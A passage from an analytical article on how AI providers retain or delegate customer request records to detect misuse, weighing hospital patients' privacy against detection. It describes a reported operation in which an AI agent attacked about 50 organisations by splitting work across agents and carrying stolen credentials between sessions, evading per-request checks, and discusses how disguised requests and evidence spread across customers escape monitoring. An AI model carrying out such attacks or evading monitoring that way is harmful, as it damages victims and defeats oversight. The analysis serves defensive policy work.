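5. The provider's staff have to be able to read it.
6. The harm this prevents outweighs the risk to the data.

Good evidence supports the claim that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Pogorelec reports that in one operation Anthropic described in September, an agent attacked roughly 50 organisations by delegating tasks to other agents, and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Each task could have looked like routine work. But neither company's announcement gives the number of cases that checks on single requests missed and stored records revealed, so the frequency of such misuse is hard to judge.

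Detecting such misuse requires some memory, almost by definition. CBINEWS quotes Gogia making this point, and he thinks the two companies disagree about how much raw text they need beyond the signals they derive from it.

For some kinds of misuse, the system may not need the text. If requests were independent, the provider could store one number per account, double it after each suspicious request, and delete everything else, because that number would contain all the information used in the calculation about the attacker. Claude's self-assessments are a compromise, since they are much shorter than a transcript but their one-sentence explanation could still mention a patient's illness.

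Scores work less well when the evidence is in a combination of questions, because they can't show that two innocent questions fit together unless the provider already knew to look for that pair. They also don't help with methods the provider discovers later. If a provider learns in July how attackers have been disguising their requests, it can search June's text for earlier victims, but June's scores came from software that wasn't designed to detect the disguise. Scores are also hard to appeal against, since the toxicologist can't show that her questions were innocent if nobody has kept them. The case for keeping some text is therefore fairly strong for the most capable models.

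The two new systems show that the provider doesn't have to hold the text, at least when the customer is honest. But moving the text changes who can lose it. Suppose a thousand hospitals each have 6,600 stored requests, and that in any year the provider has a 1% chance of a breach that exposes everything it holds, while each hospital has a 5% chance.

| Who holds the text | Largest loss from one breach | Average loss per year |
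|---|---|---|
| The provider | 6,600,000 requests | 66,000 requests |
| Each hospital | 6,600 requests | 330,000 requests |

With these invented figures, leaving the text with the hospitals rules out a catastrophe but loses more data on average. The table slightly overstates the harm from the hospitals' extra copy, because a thief who breaks into a hospital can probably reach the original charts anyway. Storing the text with customers also keeps it out of lawsuits against the provider, such as the one in which a court ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats.

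Keeping the evidence in each customer's own storage makes comparison between customers harder. An attacker who has stolen keys from ten hospitals leaves a tenth of the evidence in each one's storage. OpenAI could compare the categories of the alerts it receives, but ten mild alerts from ten customers may look like ordinary false alarms. In its announcement, Anthropic promises comparison across sessions and accounts but does not explain whether this extends across customers.

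Anthropic no longer requires that its own staff be able to read the text. It still thinks human review helps to confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, but accepts that the reviewer can work for the customer. As a result, Anthropic learns less. Its system does not use customers' conversations to train classifiers, so if a new kind of attack first appears at a bank, Anthropic's researchers may not be able to study it unless the bank chooses to share what it found. Other customers would then be exposed for longer.

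Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends partly on how long the records are kept. Help Net Security observes that Anthropic justified keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" without arguing for 30 days in particular. The risk grows roughly in proportion to the retention period, since a 60-day log holds twice as many letters as a 30-day one. The benefit depends on how patient attackers are. In the example at the start, an attacker who sends one suspicious request a day reaches 91% after 20 days, while one who sends a request every three days would need 60 days to reach the same figure.

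Providers could use confirmed cases of misuse to test how long they need to keep records. For each case, they could rerun their detectors on only the last 7, 14 or 30 days of records before its discovery, then publish how many cases each length would have caught. If seven days caught nearly all of them, a hospital could reasonably refuse to have its patients' letters kept longer.
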